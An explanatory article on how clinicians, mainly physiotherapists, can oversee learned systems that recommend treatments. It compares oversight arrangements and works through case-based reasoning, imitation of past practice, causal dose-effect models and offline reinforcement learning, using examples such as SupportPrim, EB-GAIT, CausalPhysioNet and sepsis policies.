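# Keeping clinicians in the loop when a learned system recommends treatments

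## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Software that learns from the records of past patients can now suggest which treatment to give a new patient, how much of it to give, and when to change it. Keeping a clinician in the loop means organising the work so that a physiotherapist, doctor or other clinician can see such a suggestion, question it and change it before it affects the patient. Software that works this way is a decision support system. It gives the clinician information or advice about a particular patient, and the clinician decides on the treatment.

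Professional bodies in physiotherapy agree that a clinician should stay in the loop. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026) rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement and gives priority to the physiotherapist's own judgement wherever nobody can vouch for a tool's reliability. In Britain, the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP) holds in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action* that physiotherapists remain accountable for decisions that AI has informed. Neither body specifies what the physiotherapist should do when a recommendation appears. This matters because a physiotherapist who routinely approves recommendations without checking them is formally in the loop, as is one who checks each against a fresh examination.

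### What a physiotherapist decides

An invented patient, a woman of 58, has chronic low back pain, meaning it has lasted more than three months. She rates it 7 out of 10 and is starting a course of exercise therapy. Her physiotherapist has already made several decisions and will make many more. *Standards of physiotherapy* (2023), a guideline from the profession's global body, World Physiotherapy, describes the usual ones. The physiotherapist examines the patient, screens for other conditions that could explain the symptoms, agrees with her on measurable outcomes, and makes a diagnosis to guide both the prognosis and the choice of treatment. The physiotherapist then makes an individual plan, treats her, and takes regular measurements to decide whether the plan should change. If a problem is outside the physiotherapist's competence, they refer her to another practitioner. Otherwise, they discharge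 her at the end of the course.

For the woman with back pain, this means answering some fairly ordinary questions. Should a physiotherapist treat her back at all, or does a doctor need to look first? Should she do strengthening exercises, walk more, or have manual therapy as well? How many sessions should she do a week, and with how much load (the dose)? How soon should the exercises get harder (the progression)? If she still rates her pain at 7 after a month, should she continue or stop? A learned system could suggest an answer to nearly all of these questions.

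### Why treatment choice is hard to check

A diagnosis identifies what is wrong, a prognosis forecasts how the patient will fare, and a treatment recommendation suggests what to do. Prognosis and recommendation are easy to confuse because a forecast can sound like advice. Suppose a system gives the woman a 40 per cent chance of being much better in three months. Even if that number is accurate, her physiotherapist can't tell from it whether exercise would help her more than manual therapy.

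Diagnosis is usually the easiest of the three to check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a tool that looks for fresh bleeding in head CT scans, where a radiologist decides and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. A second reader or a later scan will usually settle whether there was a bleed. A prognosis takes longer to check, but once the forecast date arrives, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened to the patient.

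Waiting doesn't show whether a recommended treatment was the best choice. If the woman exercises for eight weeks and her pain falls from 7 to 4, nobody sees the score she would have had with manual therapy or no treatment. Other patients who had manual therapy are an imperfect comparison, because clinicians choose treatments for reasons, so those patients probably differed from her to begin with. Randomised trials avoid this problem when comparing groups of patients, but they can't show how she would have done on a different treatment.

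A physiotherapist who overrides a system's recommendation cannot tell from that one patient whether the override was wise. The patient usually either improves somewhat or doesn't, and either result could have several explanations. A radiologist's mistakes, by contrast, tend to be discovered.

### Written rules and learned systems

Older decision support runs on rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, a rule might suggest graded exercise if the pain has lasted more than three months and the patient is afraid to move. A physiotherapist can read that rule and challenge it. In a learned system, the output comes at least partly from patterns in past patient data. The CSP's introductory explainer, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, describes supervised learning, the most common method in health care, in which the computer learns from examples that already include the right answer.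 Developers have used it to build tools that direct people with back pain to a suitable course of care. The woman's eight weeks of exercise illustrate the problem with relying on a "right answer" when the question is which treatment to give.

Many systems mix the two approaches. One is SupportPrim, which researchers in Norway built for physiotherapists in primary care. It is about the closest thing physiotherapy has to a learned system that recommends treatment. In *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten physiotherapists and eleven patients who had taken part in a trial of it. The patient answers a web questionnaire before the first visit, and the system turns the answers into a profile that includes pain, sleep, mood and activity. The physiotherapist examines the patient and enters a diagnosis. The system then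 finds the three most similar past patients who did well and shows the treatment they had, a method called case-based reasoning. It also shows general advice in line with clinical guidelines, so that the recommendation does not depend on past cases alone.

### Machine learning in physiotherapy today

SupportPrim is unusual because few studies of machine learning in physiotherapy come near to recommending a treatment. Reis, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning methods in physical therapy*, mapped 42 studies in clinical physiotherapy, 25 of them from after 2020. At most seven came near to recommending anything, five on clinical decision support and two on personalised care plans. The rest dealt with diagnosis (14), prognosis (7), predicting the outcome of a treatment (7), movement analysis (4) and patient monitoring (3). Only three of the 42 reported on whether the model was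 available, and Reis and colleagues found a shortage of good validation studies, which test whether a model holds up on new patients. Work on cameras that assess a patient's movements is at a similar stage. *Machine Learning-Based Computer Vision for Depth Camera-Based Physiotherapy Movement Assessment* covers 18 papers, with only about a third of the applications in clinical settings.

Chatbots have since reached the clinic without anyone installing a decision support system. In *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, a survey of 264 American rehabilitation professionals (79 of them physical therapists), 110 used generative AI in clinical practice, most of them only some of the time. Deodato, Sabot and colleagues (2025) surveyed 415 Italian physiotherapists for *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists* and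 found that two thirds had never used a chatbot in clinical practice. Only 15 per cent of those invited replied, so the true share is unknown, and use has probably grown since.

A chatbot that writes an exercise programme for a named patient is making a treatment recommendation, whatever its maker calls it. These recommendations can be good. In *GPT-4 outperforms junior expert physical therapists in sports medicine rehabilitation*, Hamrin Senorski, Piussi and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-4's answers were better than the therapists' in quality and adaptiveness, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Trials are still needed to show whether good answers improve patients' backs.

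Regulators and professional bodies have been cautious. The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba's *Guideline for Physiotherapists on the Implementation of AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the evidence on AI in physiotherapy as too limited to guide a practice standard. After a summit in Taipei in October 2026, World Physiotherapy issued eight principles for *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy* and stated that the principles neither endorse nor require the adoption of AI.

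### Five arrangements

The general literature on AI has its own labels for human involvement. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) distinguishes a human in command, who holds ultimate authority over the system; a human in the loop, who guides or corrects its outputs in real time; and a human on the loop, who supervises a low-risk system from further off. These labels are a bit coarse for a clinic, because they leave out whether the clinician thinks before or after seeing the advice. A finer division, in order of decreasing involvement, goes like this:

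1. The clinician decides first and then sees the advice.
2. The clinician sees the advice first and then decides.
3. The system drafts a plan, and the clinician approves, edits or rejects it.
4. The system manages the treatment and calls the clinician only when it raises a flag, a notice that something about the case is unusual and a person should look.
5. No clinician takes part.

Whether a clinician is really involved depends on their time, information, authority to refuse, and skill to judge the recommendation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people oversee a system effectively only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and have the right intentions. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that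 doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

When the clinician decides first, the main constraint is time. The physiotherapist examines the woman, settles on a plan, and only then opens the recommendation. This makes any disagreement easy to see, but she has to think about the case twice. Most of the therapists in the Norwegian interviews worked this way. They said SupportPrim mainly supported treatment they had already planned, and they usually left the treatment screen until the second visit, partly because going through the patient's profile took up so much of the first. Second visits in Norway last 20 to 30 minutes. There is also a danger that clinicians use the advice only to back up their own plans. Therapists showed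 patients the screen when it agreed with them and tended to keep it shut when it didn't. One had just steered a patient towards exercise and active coping when the similar cases turned out to favour stretching and passive treatment, and said, "I do not want to open that door". That may well have been good clinical judgement, but it meant the patient never heard about the disagreement.

SupportPrim's designers had intended something closer to advice first, with patient and therapist exploring the screens together before they set goals. The same software can therefore be used before or after the clinician forms a plan, depending on the clinician's habits. A clinician who sees the advice first needs to know where it came from. One therapist wondered what the system was comparing when it picked out "similar" patients, since some seemed to have nothing in common with the person in the room. Clinicians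 who see the advice first also need more skill. For some patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, the system suggested a level of activity that therapists considered unsafe, and a therapist without a plan of their own has to spot that unaided. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* offers a decent practical test, which is whether the clinician can explain the reasons, the uncertainty and the alternatives when a system proposes a change in training intensity. If the woman asks why she should have three sessions a week and not two, a clinician who can only say that the computer suggested it has failed the test.

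Approving a drafted plan is quicker, and it changes where the clinician's information comes from. The best-described example is from primary care. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 experienced primary care physicians reviewed consultations that either an AI system or another clinician had carried out. They could edit the case, and they decided whether there was enough information to send the proposed message to the patient. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. These physicians were judging a case they had only read. A physiotherapist in that position would lose more information, because much of a physiotherapy examination is watching and handling the patient, and a draft may not mention how the woman gets out of a chair. Approval is meaningful only if the reviewer can check the records or see the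 patient, and if refusing is about as easy as signing.

Calling the clinician only for flagged cases is a way to cope with having too much to review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, argues that clinician review of every message is impractical and likely to cause errors through fatigue, but that ad hoc review alone will probably miss important failures. Physiotherapists already face a milder form of this problem. In *It's a black box*, a focus-group study about knee ligament rehabilitation, some found it hard to get through even questionnaire answers in a busy clinic and wanted software to help them prioritise.

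Sterz and colleagues describe one way to decide when to call in a person. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the system goes ahead, and if it holds several, a person chooses. This suits tasks with a known correct answer, but it is much harder to apply to the woman's exercises, which have no known correct answer. A physiotherapist who takes over a flagged patient also needs time to catch up, because they haven't been following the patient's treatment.

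In the last arrangement, no clinician is in the loop as defined at the start. The CSP describes AI "physiotherapists" and chatbots that could guide home exercises and adjust the plan as the patient progresses. It also describes the risk that they fail to pass on a case that needs a human, which could delay the discovery of serious disease. Such autonomous services also raise their own questions about accountability. If the system flags some patients for a clinician to see, the clinician is in the loop only for those patients.

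The list is not a ranking from good to bad. Sterz and colleagues point to an irony that critics of oversight have noticed: developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, who then have to supervise them. The hope is that people are better with unusual cases and ethical considerations. The critics reply that there is little evidence that a person and a system together reliably do better than the better of the two alone, though both views could be right for different tasks.

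### When the loop fails

Clinicians over-rely on a system when they follow a wrong recommendation although their own judgement would have been right, and under-rely on it when they reject a right recommendation because their own judgement is wrong. If the woman's physiotherapist would have chosen exercise but follows the system's recommendation of rest, she has over-relied on it only if exercise was the better choice. Nobody sees the outcomes of both treatments, so researchers mostly study these errors in experiments where they know the right answer in advance.

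Deskilling is the loss of a skill through practicing it less. It matters in every arrangement that keeps a clinician involved, because clinicians learn to judge recommendations largely by making treatment decisions without them. Reflective practice is the habit of examining one's own decisions and their results to make better ones later. World Physiotherapy already expects this of every physiotherapist, and a recommendation that differs from their own plan gives them at least an opportunity to do it.

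## How does a learned system arrive at a treatment recommendation?

Suppose a decision support system recommends three exercise sessions a week for the woman with back pain. At least four different calculations could have produced that recommendation. The system may have looked up similar patients who did well, estimated what clinicians usually do for patients like her, or estimated how she would fare on each possible dose. Or it may have searched for the sequence of decisions, over the whole course of treatment, that leads to the best final result. Her physiotherapist needs to know which calculation the system used, because each one supports a different conclusion and can be wrong for different reasons.

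### Finding similar patients who did well

SupportPrim uses case-based reasoning, which resembles how physiotherapists already work. A therapist examines a new patient, remembers similar patients, and starts with what helped them. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024, *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*) chose the method partly for this resemblance. The software can draw on the patients of many therapists rather than one therapist's memory.

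Most of the work lies in defining "similar". SupportPrim compares patients on 29 features, including pain, sleep, work ability and mental distress. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ for its importance and a rule, simᵢ, that scores how close two patients are on it, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (as good as identical). If q is the new patient and c is a past case, their overall similarity is

S(q, c) = [w₁·sim₁(q₁, c₁) + … + wₙ·simₙ(qₙ, cₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

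In words, multiply the closeness on each feature by the feature's weight, add up the results, and divide by the total weight. Granviken and colleagues give an example with five of the features:

| Feature | Weight | New patient | Past patient | Closeness | Weight × closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental distress | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Expectations | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Pain sites | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
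| Sleep | 4 | moderate | moderate | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Work ability | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 22 | | | | 20.4 |

The similarity is 20.4 / 22, or 0.93. Another past patient matched the new one exactly on mental distress but less well on sleep, and had a similarity of 0.87.

People chose nearly all of these numbers. The researchers tried equal weights and weights computed from data, then settled on expert judgement, without a formal procedure for reaching agreement. They gave mental distress the greatest weight because it affects how well treatment works. For closeness, they often relied on the smallest difference that matters to patients, so two pain scores within 2 points of each other count as identical. Some rules are deliberately uneven. Being active zero days a week and being active one day have a closeness of only 0.4, while five days and six days have the full 1.0. A physiotherapist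 could reasonably disagree with any of these choices, and a strength of the method is that they could find the exact number they disagree with.

The three past patients shown on the screen must also have done well after three months, based on a mix of pain, function and their own rating of the change. As Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues (2023) describe in *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system*, the physiotherapist and the current patient choose which of the three to learn from. They can see how much of that person's treatment was exercise, advice or hands-on work.

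To check how close the matches were, the researchers paired each person in the collection with their best match and compared their scores on a 100-point questionnaire about the risk of long-term disability. The scores differed by an average of 9.3 points in the original collection of 105 people, and by 8.2 points when the collection held 486. This is a fairly mild test, since the questionnaire overlaps with the 29 features, and it shows only that the software finds similar patients, not that their treatments suit the new patient. With 105 cases, minus the ones that went badly, the third-nearest success may not be very similar to the new patient. That could be why one therapist in the Norwegian interviews saw nothing in common between some "similar" patients and the therapist's own patient.

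Errors in the records also matter more when a recommendation is based on three people than on thousands. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *A decision support system for upper limb rehabilitation robot*, warn that case-based reasoning is sensitive to noisy data. Their system uses written rules to set a 21-day plan for a stroke patient's arm training, and uses cases from 54 earlier patients only to adjust the settings along the way.

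### Imitating past clinicians

A system can also leave outcomes out altogether and learn what clinicians tend to do. It estimates the probability of a treatment a for a patient with features x:

p(a | x) = P(treatment = a, given features = x)

If clinicians prescribed exercise to 80 of the last 100 patients like the woman, the system estimates a probability of about 0.8 that a clinician would prescribe it to her, and so recommends exercise. Statisticians call this probability a propensity. A chatbot probably comes closest to this method when it writes an exercise plan, because it learned mostly from what people have written about treatment rather than from patients' recorded outcomes.

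The fullest recent example is *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* (Schwartz and Georgiadis, 2025), which models twelve operations that surgeons at Gillette Children's, a Minnesota hospital, perform to improve walking, mostly in children with cerebral palsy. For each operation, clinical experts picked the relevant features, such as the range of movement at the ankle. The researchers then fitted a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient. They used 7,546 assessments from 2,090 people and set aside 30 per cent for testing. The system recommends an operation when its estimated probability is above 50 per cent.

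Rare operations make models harder to train and score. Surgeons had released the inner thigh muscles in only 334 of the 7,546 limbs, so a model that never recommended the operation would have been right 96 per cent of the time. Schwartz and Georgiadis therefore trained each model on equal numbers of treated and untreated limbs. They scored it on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on limbs that had the operation and limbs that didn't. Balanced accuracy ranged from 73 to 90 per cent. Because the models were trained on equal numbers, an output of 50 per cent for a limb need not mean that surgeons operated on half of such limbs.

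These figures measure agreement with the surgeons, so a model could score 90 per cent by reproducing a bad habit. The surgeons' consistency also limits the score, because no model can predict decisions that vary between surgeons for no recorded reason. Schwartz and Georgiadis acknowledge this and describe the output as a second opinion on the question "What would Gillette do?"

The report shows clinicians what drove a recommendation by splitting each probability into Shapley values, which are the contributions of individual features. In one invented example, 15 per cent of all limbs have a certain operation. The patient's knee movement lowers that figure by 11 points and their age raises it by 6, giving this patient a probability of 10 per cent. A surgeon who thinks age should count for less can discount the recommendation accordingly.

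The hospital's usual practice had some value as a guide, since operations that followed it tended to turn out better than those that didn't. On the Gait Deviation Index, a score for the overall walking pattern, the average gain was about 10 points where surgeons had followed usual practice closely and about zero where they had departed from it, though individual results varied widely. But the hospital's overall results had been modest for decades, which is a reason not to copy its practice blindly.

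EB-GAIT therefore pairs imitation with a prediction of the outcome:

ΔY = O(x, a₁, …, a₁₂)

Here ΔY is the change in a measure such as the Gait Deviation Index, and each a is 1 if the surgeon does that operation and 0 if not. Running the model with and without an operation gives an estimate of what the operation adds. The researchers simulated what would happen if surgeons rotated the thighbone only when the operation fitted usual practice and the predicted gain was above 7.5 points. The share of limbs operated on fell from 26 to 15 per cent, and the average gain in treated limbs rose from 6 to 12 points. Following the imitation model alone led to more surgery and no better outcomes.

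Part of the jump from 6 to 12 follows from the set-up, because the simulation treats only limbs with a large predicted gain and then reports that predicted gain. The predictions are also imprecise. For the Gait Deviation Index, the range that should contain 90 per cent of results is about 25 points wide, more than three times the 7.5-point threshold. Schwartz and Georgiadis themselves call some of their ranges comically wide.

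### Why a helpful treatment can look harmful

Clinicians don't assign treatments at random, and any system that compares outcomes between treatments has to account for that. In an invented example, 100 patients with back pain had intensive physiotherapy and another 100 had a light programme. The table shows how many recovered.

| | Intensive | Light |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 48 of 100 (48%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |
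| Mild cases | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Intensive physiotherapy does better by 10 points among mild cases and by the same amount among severe cases, but in the top row it seems to do harm. The top row is misleading because of confounding by indication. The physiotherapists sensibly gave the intensive programme to the patients who were worse off, and those patients were less likely to recover on any programme.

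If the records include severity, a simple fix is to calculate the recovery rate within each severity group, then average the rates in proportion to each group's share of all patients. Half of the 200 patients are mild cases and half are severe, so the adjusted recovery rate is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 per cent for the intensive programme and (70 + 30) / 2 = 50 per cent for the light one. The intensive programme, which looked harmful before the adjustment, now looks helpful on the same data.

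If the records don't include severity, nobody can draw the lower two rows. Adding patients doesn't help, because a million records with the same gap would give the same wrong answer more precisely. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, treats this as the core difficulty in learning from intensive-care records, because the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures. The problem is probably worse in physiotherapy, where a therapist may go gently because a patient winces on the stairs or seems frightened of bending, and neither is likely to be entered in a database field.

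### Estimating the effect of each dose

A system that estimates effects tries to make the severity correction for many features at once. The most developed attempt in physiotherapy comes from van Remmerden, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized physiotherapy effect modeling with continuous causal machine learning*. They built CausalPhysioNet, a neural network that estimates how an older person's independence changes with the weekly minutes of physiotherapy. The quantity they want is

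m(t, x) = E[Y(t) | X = x]

where x describes the patient, t is the dose in minutes, and Y(t) is the score the patient would have on that dose. E stands for the expected, or average, value. Calculating m for every t gives a curve for that one patient, and the best dose is wherever the curve is most favourable.

Records show Y(t) only at the dose the patient actually had. The network can learn from them the average score of similar people who had dose t, or E[Y | T = t, X = x]. Certain assumptions must hold for this to equal E[Y(t) | X = x], the average score if all similar people had dose t. The most demanding is that x includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Similar people must also have received a range of doses, so that there are people to compare.

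The training data came from 22,216 older adults receiving community care in Ontario, with an average age of 83. The researchers narrowed 613 variables down to 14 covariates, the patient features the model uses, including age, sex, cognition, depression, falls, unsteady gait, continence and the starting score for daily living. The dose is the minutes of physiotherapy in one week. The outcome, about three months later, is a score for activities such as bathing, dressing and walking, from 0 (independent) to 28 (totally dependent). The covariates do not include a recent stroke or fracture, or why the person was referred for physiotherapy, which are fairly obvious reasons for giving more of it.

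Van Remmerden and colleagues compared the network with several other methods. Linear regression assumes that each extra minute has the same effect. The X-Learner estimates effects flexibly but compares only two options, so minutes must be grouped into "more" or "less". The researchers set the cutoff at 45 minutes for their two-option benchmark. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily, in points on the 28-point scale.

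| Test | Linear regression | X-Learner | CausalPhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, on the dose they had | 4.09 | 3.69 | 3.79 |
| Matched patients, on a different dose | 6.49 | 4.19 | 3.89 |
| A separate group in home care | 3.93 | 5.10 | 3.85 |

On doses that patients actually received, CausalPhysioNet and the X-Learner did about equally well. In the home-care group, plain linear regression came within a tenth of a point of the neural network on this measure, though its average error was larger (3.67 points versus 2.29).

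CausalPhysioNet's big advantage over linear regression is in the middle row, which covers doses the patient didn't have. A recommendation depends most on those predictions, but this is also the weakest of the three tests. Nobody can observe how an 85-year-old woman who had 45 minutes would have done on 15, so the researchers used the score of a similar person who did have 15. They could match only 2,138 people, who were far more independent at the start than those in the training data (an average starting score of 3.5, against 12.7). The matching also relies on recorded features. If therapists gave more minutes for an unrecorded reason, the matched pairs would have the same distortion as the model, and the test would not reveal it.

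The curves themselves are the interesting part for a clinician. In a random sample of 134 matched people, van Remmerden and colleagues found four kinds:

- In 43.7 per cent, daily living improved as the minutes went up.
- In 27.2 per cent, the curve was flat, so physiotherapy seemed to make no difference.
- In 13.6 per cent, daily living got worse with more minutes.
- In 15.5 per cent, the curve was noisy or mixed.

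For one person, the predicted benefit over no physiotherapy peaked at 2.2 points, at about 60 minutes a week. The experts on the team considered 2 points enough to matter. For another, the predicted benefit was small until about 90 minutes. The model's typical error in predicting a score was almost 4 points, larger than the 2.2-point benefit. Error in predicting a score differs from error in estimating an effect, and some of it is ordinary unpredictability, but its size still suggests caution about reading one person's curve to the nearest ten minutes.

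The worsening curves need particular care. The researchers suggest that some people may have had too much therapy, which can cause pain or stiffness. But about two thirds of these curves came from people with a history of falls, which the researchers say may be a sign of frailty. If frailer people received more physiotherapy and then declined for other reasons, the curve would look the same. A clinician who cut someone's sessions because of such a curve could take help away from a person who needs it.

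The curves are also less reliable at high doses. The average in the training data was 20 minutes a week, and most people had little or none, so an optimum at 90 minutes is based on few patients. Van Remmerden and colleagues call such features of the curves exploratory. The system uses one week's dose to represent three months. The researchers defend this by noting that only 7.7 per cent of people who had physiotherapy stopped between assessments, but that is weak evidence that their minutes stayed the same.

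CausalPhysioNet lost more accuracy than any other method when information was missing. When the researchers removed one covariate at random and retrained the models, its error rose by 0.79 points, compared with 0.04 for linear regression and 0.03 for the X-Learner. With three covariates removed, the increases were 1.46, 0.48 and 0.88 respectively. A simpler model might well be better in a clinic where forms are often incomplete. The researchers recommend that any clinical version check for essential information before it gives a prediction.

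### Reinforcement learning for a sequence of decisions

A dose curve treats the decision as if it were made only once. The woman's physiotherapist will decide again next week, with new information, and what they do this week affects the options they have then. Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* that deciding each week whether to give just one treatment, for 26 weeks, allows 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible plans.

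Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for problems of this kind. It describes them with four terms:

- The state, s, is the patient's condition at a given step, such as pain, function and weeks since the start.
- The action, a, is what the clinician does, such as raising the load or keeping it the same.
- The reward, r, is a number for how good the result is.
- The policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

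The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

V(π) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To find it, the system estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming that the best available action follows at every later step:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In an invented example, if the physiotherapist keeps the load the same, the woman stays in a stable state worth 60. If they raise it, there is a 70 per cent chance that she gets stronger (worth 80) and a 30 per cent chance of a flare-up (worth 40). With no immediate reward and γ = 1, raising the load is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, so the policy is to raise it despite the risk of a flare-up.

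Somebody has to choose the reward, and the recommendations follow from that choice. Liew and colleagues want clinicians and patients to set it together, for example by deciding how much weight to give the hand compared with the shoulder and elbow.

A program that plays a game can learn by trying millions of moves, but researchers building a system to treat patients mostly have to work from old records. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain its design in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and divided treatment into four-hour steps. The actions were doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The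 reward was survival at 90 days rather than blood pressure, because treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes made survival worse.

Komorowski and colleagues also limited the system to actions that clinicians took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the treatment it recommended. In the remaining states, almost a third of the total, 5 per cent or fewer had. They said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

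How can anyone tell from old records whether a new policy is better? The usual approach gives each past patient a weight, by multiplying together, for every step of their treatment,

π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where μ is the clinicians' usual policy. Patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends count for a lot, and the rest count for little or nothing. Critics of the AI Clinician used this approach to score a policy of giving no drugs at all, and it usually beat the real clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that such a test discards every patient who received a drug and so keeps only the healthiest. This is confounding by indication again. They denied that it explained their own results, since their system recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and not less. That answers the crude version of the objection, but unrecorded reasons for treatment could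 still bias the estimate in subtler ways.

The weights cause a further problem, shown in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025). If a policy differs a lot from normal practice, very few past patients were treated as it recommends, so its estimated score depends on those few. On sepsis records, with a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), the clinicians scored 71.6. A policy that picked treatments at random got the highest score, 97.9, but that estimate rested on the equivalent of about 1.6 patients' data.

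Their remedy is to stay close to what clinicians already do. For each state, the policy considers only the k most common treatments:

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) / Z if a is among the k most common, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by Z, the combined probability of those k treatments, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If physiotherapists choose exercise for 50 per cent of patients in a given state, manual therapy for 30 per cent and other treatments for the rest, then with k = 2 the policy gives exercise 62.5 per cent and manual therapy 37.5 per cent. With k = 1 it always recommends exercise. In rheumatoid arthritis, the estimate for the k = 1 policy was based on the equivalent of about 406 patients' data, compared with 3 to 7 for policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the policy was estimated to do better than current practice. However, such a policy can never recommend a treatment that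 clinicians rarely try.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Wiens and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends, day by day, whether hospital patients who need oxygen should get a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The system learned from 29,765 hospital stays between 2015 and 2018, with a reward of 100 when a patient left alive and −100 when a patient died. The researchers tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. In 36 of the 60 patient states it distinguishes, the choice made little difference to the outcome, so the system leaves the decision to the clinician. In 22 states it recommends what most clinicians did. In the remaining 2 it always recommends the drug, though clinicians gave it in those states only about a third of the time.

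In estimates from old records, the death rate fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent among patients who passed through one of those 2 states, and from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent across all patients. The difference across all patients was borderline and could be due to chance. When the researchers made the system give a recommendation in every state, they couldn't find any policy they could evaluate reliably.

In 2025, Kalitmouttou and colleagues published OVISS, a study that used the records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor in sepsis. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy adds it when the dose of the first drug, norepinephrine, reaches about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians typically waited until 0.37. The projected odds of death were about a fifth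 lower under the policy. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, also explains how to work out what it would take to overturn such a finding. With an E-value of 1.46, an unrecorded variable that made both treatment and the outcome 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole association, and being visibly sicker could easily have an effect that large.

A randomised trial avoids the problem. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at an early (0.1) or late (0.4) threshold, though clinicians may depart from it for individual patients. The trial tests the idea behind the OVISS policy rather than the policy itself.

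Newer designs still face a trade-off between copying clinicians and improving on them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that imitation stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while pursuing the best outcome leads towards treatments that the records can't verify. That system selects the treatment before writing its rationale, so the rationale can't influence the choice, but a clinician who finds it persuasive hasn't checked the calculation behind the treatment. Other researchers train a simulated patient and try out policies on it, but *Medical world models* (2026) warns that this can amplify bias if the simulation is wrong. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked one system against 6,928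 past patients and found that its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases, where help matters most.

### What a clinician can conclude from each method

A case-based system can show the woman's physiotherapist that similar patients recovered after a treatment, but not that the treatment was the reason, because some of them would have recovered anyway. Keeping only the successes makes this worse. Suppose 100 past patients closely resemble her. Eighty did exercise and 40 of them recovered, while 20 had manual therapy and 14 recovered. The system draws on 54 successes, 40 of which involve exercise, so the three nearest will probably be mostly exercise cases. Yet the recovery rate was 50 per cent with exercise and 70 per cent with manual therapy, though even that difference might only reflect which patients got which treatment. A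 physiotherapist looking at three encouraging cases should want to know how many similar patients had the same treatment and did badly.

A model that imitates past practice can predict what a clinician's colleagues would probably do. This helps someone new to a clinic, and a large difference between the clinician's choice and the model's prediction is a decent reason to look at the case again. But the model also repeats past mistakes. Schwartz and Georgiadis report that surgeons at their hospital used to rotate the thighbone in some children whose examination showed a twist but whose feet pointed normally when they walked. The results were clearly poor, and a model trained on those years would learn to recommend the operation. Similarly, if a physiotherapy clinic has always given massage for chronic back pain, a model trained on its records will recommend massage.

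Effect estimation predicts how the woman would do on one dose compared with another, which is what the physiotherapist wants to know. The estimate depends on the assumption that the records contain every important reason for the choice of dose, and accurate predictions on the same records can't confirm that. The physiotherapist may be better able to judge this assumption than the developers are. If the physiotherapist would have chosen her dose because of something that isn't among the model's inputs, past therapists probably did the same, and the curve deserves less trust.

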